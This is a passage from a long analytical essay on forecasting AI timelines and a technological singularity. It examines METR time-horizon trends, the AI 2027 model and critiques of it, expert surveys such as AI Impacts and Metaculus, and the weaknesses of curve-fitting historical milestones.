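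A month-long time horizon in software would not show that AI can automate AI research. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score them all, which leaves little room for value judgements. None involves working with or against other agents, few require economy with a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. Research also involves deciding which task is worth doing. A month-long horizon in software would also be weak evidence about other kinds of work. METR recognised that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task, and in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) it extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, mostly with weaker data.

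There is also no agreed horizon at which research becomes automated. If the requirement were ten working years instead of one month, reaching it would take another 6.9 doublings, adding 1.7 years on the 89-day trend and 3.9 years on the 207-day trend. The measurements can't settle which threshold is right, because no model has come close to either.

### Models in which the doublings get shorter

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tried to estimate the threshold and the date together. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecast when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The median forecast was roughly 2028.

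One of the group's two methods extended METR's trend. Its main inputs were:

- the current time horizon and its doubling time
- the horizon a superhuman coder would need
- the extra time needed to make such a system fast and cheap enough
- how much AI would speed up AI research along the way
- whether the doubling time would stay constant or shrink.

In the shrinking case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave two arguments for this. First, going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. Second, an AI that could match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

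The blogger titotal criticised the curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether AI can currently do 16-hour tasks or 16-minute ones. The model therefore made little use of the measurement it was supposed to be based on. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly. Extended backwards, it implies that the doubling twelve doublings ago took three and a half times as long as today's. titotal further argued that the forecasters had chosen the curve's parameters by judgement without saying clearly enough how much depended on them.

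Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, accepted some of these criticisms and corrected the published material, but he continued to defend shrinking doubling times. One of his arguments seems right: if AI comes to match people at every length of task, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. But this doesn't establish when the faster growth starts, or that each doubling time should be 10% shorter than the last.

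The disagreement matters much more for longer horizons. Starting from 16 hours, the shrinking curve reaches a one-month horizon after 3.0 times the initial doubling time, compared with 3.4 for a steady exponential. If the initial doubling time is 131 days, the difference is about seven weeks. For a ten-year horizon, the multiples are 6.6 and 10.3, and the difference is sixteen months. The shrinking curve reaches an infinite horizon slightly before the steady one reaches ten years. If automated research needs very long horizons, a forecast of when it will arrive therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

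The data so far fit neither side perfectly. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* noted that AI 2027's curve, which assumes shrinking doubling times, put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter did not expect a model eight times better by then. None arrived, but Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in the first half of 2026, so the curve was off by months rather than years. The curve rises very steeply after that point. According to Naam, the original scenario had AI completing tasks that take people months by late 2026.

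The group's next model, from December 2025, simulates how computing, human researchers and AI together drive progress, rather than only extrapolating the time horizon by date. When Lifland set every input to his own median estimate, the model gave May 2031 for an automated coder, March 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence. This isn't quite a median forecast, because the uncertainties in the inputs don't necessarily cancel out. Kokotajlo's own estimate was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The group has since revised its dates, after estimating in April 2026 that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

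The gap of more than three years between Lifland's first and last milestones reflects a forecast of how much coding automation will speed up everything else, which METR's data do not measure. That speedup depends on whether automated research can more than offset diminishing returns.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a partial check on METR's trend. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it covers more than software and doesn't depend on measurements of how long tasks take people. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

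Points on the index have no natural meaning, and no score corresponds to the automation of research, so a forecaster has to convert the index into another measure to get a date. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Between GPT-5 and Astra the index rose by almost 16 points a year, which implies 3.1 doublings a year, or one every 116 days. This falls between METR's two recent doubling times. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the rule is based on data from the same models, so a very different result was unlikely for the period they cover.

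The index also helps test whether 2026 brought a sudden jump. Mythos Preview stood out on METR's chart, but Marcus points out that it was close to the existing trend on the ECI. Coding may have improved faster than other abilities, or METR's estimate may have been too noisy to establish a jump.

Anthropic's figures do suggest faster growth. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the company, which keeps its own version of the index. The score on that version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's index includes unreleased models, so it could be an early sign of what the public index will show. But Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto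 freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index measures easily checked tasks, that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

If the ECI kept rising at 16 points a year and the rule of thumb held, the 80% horizon would reach a working month around the beginning of 2028. It is unclear whether an AI with that score could do a month of anyone's actual job.

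### Benchmark success and real work

Naam challenges the forecasts using data that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that models handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR's time horizon gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the length of tasks models could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

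Part of that gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to the problem, while a company's researchers already know their own code. METR estimated that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the unexplained part of OpenAI's gap from a factor of 33 to about 3.

The 80% standard may account for more of the gap. In real work, an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length, such as a vague instruction or a broken tool. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the same *b* as GPT-5 has an 80% horizon of about 2.9 hours. If 15% of all attempts also failed for unrelated reasons, its 80% horizon would drop to 32 minutes, while its 50% horizon would drop only to about 10 hours. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and tool errors, and says his conclusions hold under different adjustments. Even so, a number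 this sensitive to unrelated failures is a poor basis for saying that AI is 33 times worse than forecasters thought.

His claim of slow growth would weaken the forecasts more, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low starting point but not for a longer doubling time. However, four months is a short period, and researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they give it harder tasks as models improve, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the models' abilities.

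Other evidence from 2026 doesn't depend on what staff choose to delegate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

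METR has also tested AI research directly, by measuring how much money one can spend on an AI before a person becomes the better buy. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each got up to $10,000 per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People became the cheaper option at a budget between zero and $3,300, depending on the model. The contest is a hard test, since 82 rounds of improvement had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. But much of AI research consists of making further gains on systems that experts have already improved.

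These results fit the pattern in METR's list of differences. AI has improved fastest where a program can check the answer, which is also where developers can most easily train it and METR can most easily measure it. There is good evidence that AI will do month-long programming tasks with clear goals in 2027 or 2028. A forecast of automated research also needs an estimate of how long judgement will take to catch up, and there is no comparable series of measurements for judgement. If OpenAI's 16-minute horizon of October 2026 doubled every 131 days, it would reach a working month in early 2030, or later if Naam is right about its growth.

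## The case for pooling expert judgement

Every method described so far depends on at least one choice that its own data can't settle, such as how much detail an emulation needs or what time horizon would automate research. Reasonable people choose differently and so arrive at very different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares five formal models whose medians range from 2052, for Cotra's biological anchors, to beyond 3000. Anyone who trusts none of these models can instead ask many informed people for their estimates and combine the answers.

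In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the organisation's surveys, argues that governments already rely on a guess about a technology's future when they decide whether to speed it up or restrain it. She says the pooled guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess, though she accepts that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better still.

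Pooling works because individual errors cancel out. If 1,600 people each miss the true date by about 20 years in random directions, their average will typically miss by only half a year. Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. If all 1,600 also lean ten years late because they read the same papers, their average will be about ten years late, no matter how many similar people are added.

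### The event behind each date

Surveys rarely ask when a singularity will occur, so readers have to check which event each result refers to. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and about full automation of labour, when they could do the same for every occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, has one question on "weakly general AI" and another on the first general AI system.

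The publication Cybernews came closest to asking about Good's loop. In October 2026 it polled 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps create a better version of itself and the process continues with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought this already existed and another 21% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and on a generous reading of the definition, an AI that merely helps create its successor already exists.

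| Source | Event | Asked | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Institute's experts | Most panellists agree AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Most panellists agree AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
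| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |

Two surveys can also use the same name for different events. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts defines the same term much more strictly, so the dates forecast in the two surveys aren't comparable.

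### From thousands of answers to one curve

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they have thought about forecasting. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six such venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

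Each respondent who gets the HLMI question supplies three points. Half of them name the number of years until they would give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half give the probability that it happens within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the 2023 round, the analysts turned these points into a date in three steps:

1. They fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points, which gave that person's probability for every year.
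2. For each year, they averaged the probabilities across all respondents.
3. They took the year in which the average reached 50% as the headline date.

Averaging gives sceptics a lot of influence over the later part of the curve. If 60% of respondents are certain that the event will happen by 2040 and 40% are certain it never will, the average reaches 60% by 2040 and never rises further. Something like this happened with the 2023 forecasts of full automation of labour. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that most answers for 2080 and 2100 sat in two clusters, near 0% and near 100%. The pooled curve didn't reach 80% until 2843, which matches neither group's view.

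Adamczewski used the median respondent's probability instead of the average and merged the answers about tasks and occupations. This gave a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts' headline 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from the same survey, was 2047, so the analyst's choices moved the date by 26 years. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better method, and more strongly recommends reporting the spread of opinion, which was very wide. A quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

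The choice of curve matters less. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. For one respondent, who thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that matched every point exactly, the pooled result barely changed.

The newest HLMI date is 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. The respondents therefore answered before most of the growth in METR's time horizons, so we can't tell from this survey how that growth has changed their views.

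The HLMI date is also conditional. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption and to consider when HLMI will be feasible, even if nobody adopts it. This assumption rules out a war or a long halt to AI research, so the same respondents would presumably give a later date without it.

### How the wording changes the date

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who were asked to name years for given probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2040, while those who were asked to give probabilities for given years put it at 2057. AI Impacts assigned the two wordings at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups can't explain the gap. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, and it would have been different if AI Impacts had used only one wording.

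The raw answers show the same thing without curve-fitting. Among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. People with a settled view would give about the same answer either way. Most respondents probably work out an estimate on the spot, and the numbers in the question influence it.

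The effect varies by question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about when AI will have experiences, also used both wordings and found no significant difference between them. Researchers who gave probabilities gave a median of 70% for 2100, while those who named years gave 2100 as the median date for a 90% chance. This difference is in the usual direction but may be due to chance.

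Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect. In 2023 the forecast date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. In the newest round the dates are 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years. These dates are hard to reconcile because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI.

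Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labour is forecast later than HLMI because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. The wording doesn't support this, since respondents to both questions are told to consider feasibility, not adoption, though some may have ignored the instruction. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how the questions are presented. Respondents are told to assume that science continues undisrupted only in the HLMI question. Before the question about all labour, they also estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, followed by that of an occupation they expect to be among the last.

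That second difference is the more plausible cause. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. It's less clear which answer is better. Thinking about particular jobs may correct a careless first guess, or it may make people focus too much on one difficult example. Respondents tended to name jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated, which suggests that they found it especially hard to imagine automating their own work. The pooled date for automating AI researchers was also later than the date for HLMI, although AI research is itself a set of tasks.

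AI Impacts also estimated the date in a third way, which gives some support to the earlier of its survey's two dates. It asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the survey's 24 years for HLMI and far from its 93 years for all labour. A constant speed may even be too slow, since 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. But it is hard to know what fraction of the distance remains, and human-level performance in one area doesn't imply HLMI.

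### What researchers expect after HLMI

The surveys also include questions about what would follow HLMI, which are the closest they come to the singularity. One describes Good's feedback loop, the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer in 2023 was that this argument had an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

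Two further questions ask for probabilities at fixed times after HLMI.

| Event | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. The answers are consistent with a transition lasting a decade or two. If the chance rises steadily between the two times the survey asked about, a dramatic speed-up becomes more likely than not about 16 years after HLMI, and machines vastly better than people about 24 years after. Counting from 2042, those dates are roughly 2058 and 2066. Adding medians like this is crude, and no respondent gave these dates directly, but they represent the survey better than treating 2042 as a forecast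 of the singularity.

### A standing panel and an open crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of people repeatedly. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Institute asks for specific, measurable forecasts and scores them as the outcomes come in, which isn't possible with a survey about the distant future.

In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts gave a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median is later than the year quoted in headlines. The definition of AGI also makes the date later, because an AI that outperformed most professionals in most office jobs would transform the economy but still not qualify if it were mediocre at one of them.

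The Institute lets the panel decide whether AGI has arrived instead of writing an exam for it. This protects the question against an AI that passes an exam but can't do the work. However, forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology, and experts may keep disagreeing about AGI long after machines can do the jobs. In the Cybernews poll, 22% said AGI already exists, while 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough.

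Metaculus instead lists tests that a system must pass. For weakly general AI, a single system must pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on the first general AI system requires passing a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, scoring highly on exam questions across many subjects, solving programming problems well and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions.

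In late July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so these dates reflect much more recent evidence than AI Impacts' 2042. They also refer to much easier events. A system could meet every test for the first general AI system and still be unable to do a surgeon's job or run a research programme. But the model car requirement makes the stronger version's date depend on robotics, which Good's loop might not need.

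Definitions can't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data often reach very different conclusions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the spread in the Institute's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

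### Who answers

A low response rate is a problem only if the people who didn't respond would have given different dates. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought this likely, because researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened a survey on its future. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and has since fallen to 10%.

AI Impacts tries to prevent and measure this kind of selection. In 2023 it paid each respondent $50, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who started, 95% finished. Only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when something like HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have made up most of the sample.

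The researchers looked up public information on 369 people who responded to the survey and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, but citation counts had no significant effect on when people expected HLMI. People whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

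This makes it possible to estimate the bias. About 39% of those who dated HLMI had studied in Asia. If people who studied in Asia had responded at the average rate, their share would have been about 46%. Because their dates were 11 years earlier, the extra seven percentage points would move the average by less than a year, which is negligible compared with the 17-year gap between the two wordings.

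The check covers only characteristics that AI Impacts could look up, so it can't rule out that, among people with similar careers, those who expect AI soon are more likely to respond. The more serious gap is that it doesn't cover people AI Impacts never invited. AI Impacts draws its list from papers published at certain venues, and leading AI companies now publish less there, so their researchers are probably under-represented. These researchers see models before release, but they also own shares in the companies and work among people who believe in fast progress. Including more of them would make the sample better informed but less independent.

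### How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check these projects' long-range forecasts of AGI, because none of the dates has arrived. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, researchers can't learn whether events that experts call 50% likely happen about half the time. The first AI Impacts dates won't help much. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so if it doesn't arrive by then, the outcome will be the one they considered 90% likely.

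Experts have been too cautious on shorter-range questions, where some results are already in. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Experts also underestimated progress in a tournament the Institute ran in 2022. They gave AI an 8.6% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

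The superforecasters' worse result suggests that a good general forecasting record may not carry over to AI. Such forecasters tend to do well by starting from how often similar things have happened before and adjusting slowly, which works poorly when progress is unusually fast. Shared errors also matter more than individual ones. If most forecasters underestimated the same benchmarks, their errors were not independent, and averaging could not have removed them.

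This probably justifies moving the AGI dates somewhat earlier, but AI has improved faster on benchmarks than in practical work. An expert who underestimated exam results could have overestimated how much those results are worth in a job, and the two errors would partly cancel. The best evidence will come from forecasts of practical work. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, including fine-tuning a language model without help and folding laundry as well as a shop assistant. By 2033 there will be enough outcomes to show whether researchers' dates for tasks like these tend to be too early or too late.

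## The case against dating a singularity from fitted curves

Most of the dates so far come from fitting a curve to past data and extending it. Kurzweil did this with computing prices, von Foerster with population, and forecasters who use METR's time horizons do it with AI. Sceptics reply that curves can fit the same past data equally well and diverge widely afterwards, and that a forecaster's choice of which data to fit often determines the date.

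### Knees and ceilings

On an ordinary chart, an exponential looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upwards. People call the bend the "knee" and treat it as the moment when change became explosive. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, points out in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the knee's position depends only on where the chart stops. If a quantity doubles every ten years, extending the chart by ten years doubles the height of the vertical axis, and the curve keeps the same shape with its knee ten years later. Once the chart is extended by a few decades, the stretch that looks vertical today will look flat.

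S-curves cause more trouble because they start out looking like exponentials. A logistic curve falls below its initial exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower, and at half the ceiling it is half as high. If the data contain errors of 10%, forecasters can't detect a ceiling until growth has reached roughly a tenth of it. In practice it takes longer, because they have to estimate the exponential from the same data.

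Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, fitted both curves to seven annual figures for how much data the world produces, the last of which were projections. Both curves had correlations above 0.999 with these figures. The table gives some of the values calculated from his two formulas, in exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

| Year | Figure he used | Exponential | Logistic |
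|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 487 | 501 | 488 |
| 2010 | 1,143 | 1,123 | 1,142 |
| 2012 | 2,502 | 2,518 | 2,499 |
| 2015 | – | 8,457 | 6,270 |
| 2020 | – | 63,700 | 11,800 |

Makarenko's exponential and logistic curves for the amount of data produced each year differ by less than 1% in 2012 but by a factor of more than five in 2020. He chose the logistic, which levels off at 13,200 exabytes a year, because on the exponential the number of bits produced would exceed the number of particles in the universe by 2342. But IDC, a market-research firm whose estimates he had used, later put the total for 2020 at about 64,000 exabytes, almost exactly on the exponential he had rejected. The particle limit was a good reason to expect growth to level off some time before 2342, but it didn't show whether that would happen by 2020. Likewise, knowing that every exponential ends is not enough to date a singularity,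 because the date depends on when the growth ends.

Extending an exponential too far can also produce absurd, or at least very surprising, results. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) found that the functional part of the most complex genomes has doubled about every 376 million years. Extending that trend back to a single unit of DNA puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, more than five billion years before the Earth formed. They conclude that life came from elsewhere. Other biologists think that early evolution was much faster, so the trend doesn't reach back that far. The fitted line is the same under both explanations, so choosing between them depends on what is known about early life.

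### The chart of historical milestones

The most ambitious of Kurzweil's charts runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Its data come from the physicist Theodore Modis, who in 2002 merged lists of major events from thirteen sources into 28 milestones. Most milestones combine several events. For example, the 25th includes the steam engine and the French and American revolutions, and the 28th, dated 1995, includes the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to 45 years. When Kurzweil plotted each gap against how long ago it began, with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line.

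Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, shows that it is hyperbolic. He used a step that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had taken in 2003, which was to turn each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. The best fit was then

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

The formula gives a rate of about one milestone a century in 1829 and one a millennium in AD 29. Because its constant is close to 2, each milestone comes roughly halfway between the previous one and 2029. The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, while an exponential curve accounts for 28%.

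Korotayev then fitted the same kind of curve to Panov's list of 20 turning points and got 2027. Panov had used a different method on the same list and got 2004, so the choice of method moved the date by 23 years.

The excellent fit also narrows down the date less than it seems to. Whether the curve ends in 2029 or 2100 makes no difference to how well it fits an event 100 million years ago, so only the last half-dozen gaps between events help date the singularity. A standard statistical test on the 26 gaps in Modis's list can't rule out any date from roughly 2005 to 2055.

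Korotayev doesn't expect a singularity in 2029 either. He points out that world population followed the same type of curve and began to diverge from it in the early 1970s, decades before von Foerster's date. In his view, the date marks the end of a long acceleration, and the slowdown began around 1973.

### Whether the list-makers made the curve

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that many of the early events on Kurzweil's chart were picked arbitrarily. Arbitrary choices would normally scatter the points, yet Kurzweil's form a neat line. A 2006 blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, offers an explanation. If a list-maker spreads events evenly along a timeline with equally spaced marks at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, the age of each event will be a fixed multiple of the age of the next. For example, if the ages are 80, 40, 20 and 10 years, the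 gaps are 40, 20 and 10 years, each half the age of the event that begins it. The rate of events then follows a hyperbola ending on the day the list was made, even if history did not accelerate.

The apparent acceleration in lists of historical turning points may come from how people remember the past. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list, in which the time remaining until about 2040 keeps halving. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he places writing 64 human lifetimes before that date, the invention of printing in China 16 lifetimes before it, and the end of the Cold War half a lifetime before it. He then suggests that individuals and societies may give equal amounts of memory to exponentially longer stretches of the past, which would produce such a list. He repeats this doubt in the abstract of a related paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of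 History*.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum noticed that one of Kurzweil's charts stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that a chart with a logarithmic time axis can't validly be extended and can't reach into the future anyway, and that he had only meant to show past acceleration. This is a fair defence of his forecast, but it means the chart provides no date.

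Kelly extended Drum's point, arguing that any log-log chart will point to "now", so that Benjamin Franklin would have seen a singularity in 1800. This goes too far, because if major events had occurred at a steady rate and a list-maker had recorded all of them, the gaps between them would form a flat line. A sloping line means that either history sped up or the list-maker left out more of the distant past than the recent past, but the chart can't show which.

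To answer the charge that he had picked events arbitrarily, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan. They all show acceleration, so his own choice of events can't have produced the pattern. But Modis made his list by merging thirteen sources, including those three, so it largely summarizes the other lists and doesn't independently confirm them.

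Panov's list is a much better test because, as Korotayev found, Panov and Modis worked separately and shared no sources. Panov relied mainly on Russian scholarship. Only one event has roughly the same name and date on both lists, yet the fitted curves are almost identical. This rules out copying and makes deliberate selection very unlikely, but the lists may still share a bias toward recent events. Two people who each try to cover four billion years in two or three dozen events will probably both list events more sparsely the further back they go.

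If history is converging on a date, lists compiled in different periods should give the same date, whereas if memory produces the curve, later lists should give later dates. Korotayev reports several earlier calculations that help to check this.

| List-maker | Calculation made | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, historian | 1909 | 1921 or 2025 |
| Sergey Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Alexander Panov | 2003 | 2004 |
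| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2006 | About 2040 |

Three of the four calculations were made within five years of one another, so they are little help. Adams's is old enough to be useful, but he gave two dates. The first, only twelve years after he wrote, is what the memory explanation predicts, and the second agrees with Korotayev's fits. The best evidence that some of the acceleration was real comes from population estimates, which don't depend on anyone's view of what was important. They support acceleration over the few centuries for which the estimates are good, but provide no evidence about the billions of years before.

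### Modis's slowdown and the missing milestones

Modis thinks his own data point to a slowdown. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), he defines the complexity that a milestone adds as

ΔC = *I* / Δ*T*,

where *I* is its importance and Δ*T* is the number of years until the next one. He treats all 28 milestones as equally important, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap simply adds half as much complexity as one followed by a 25-year gap. He then fits a logistic and an exponential to the results, counting along the horizontal axis in milestones instead of years. The fits are about equally good except at the last point, which the exponential overestimates. The logistic puts the world almost exactly halfway to its ceiling, at 50.1%, with complexity now at its peak rate of growth.

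| Next milestones | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

According to Modis, none of the five milestones that the exponential predicted has appeared, and nothing in the past 25 years compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. That is good evidence against the exponential, but the curve was bound to fail because each gap in the right-hand column is a little less than half the one before, which implies infinitely many milestones by about 2022. Its failure barely weakens the case for Kurzweil's 2045, because that date comes largely from hardware trends, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it.

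Modis himself also judged whether any milestones had appeared, though his forecast required that there be none before 2033. In 2024 he suggested that AI, the obvious candidate, might form part of the 2033 milestone, together with advances in robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering and a human mission to Mars. But his 2025 paper, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counts AI among the recent milestones.

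If AI's milestone dates from 2022, when ChatGPT came out, it arrived 27 years after the previous one. The logistic curve predicted a gap of 38 years and the exponential 14, so both would be off by more than a decade. The previous two gaps were 50 and 45 years, so a 27-year gap would mean that change is still speeding up, contrary to Modis's main conclusion. But he dates a cluster by averaging the dates of its events, and this one isn't over. If it continues into the 2040s, its average date could easily end up near 2033, as the logistic predicted.

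Modis gave a good reason in 2012 to wait before judging recent milestones. When told that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, he asked whether people would know what it was in a thousand years. AI has a far stronger claim than Facebook, but nobody in 2026 can compare it fairly with the invention of agriculture. Until someone can, the 29th milestone can't settle which curve is right, and the difference between Modis's two fits depends mostly on the latest few points.

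Modis supports his claim of a slowdown with an argument from physics. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the pattern becomes more complicated and then simpler, until the mixture is uniform. But this happens in a closed system, and Modis accepts that the world his milestones describe is open. The analogy also does not imply that complexity should peak around the year 2000.

### Waves of AI

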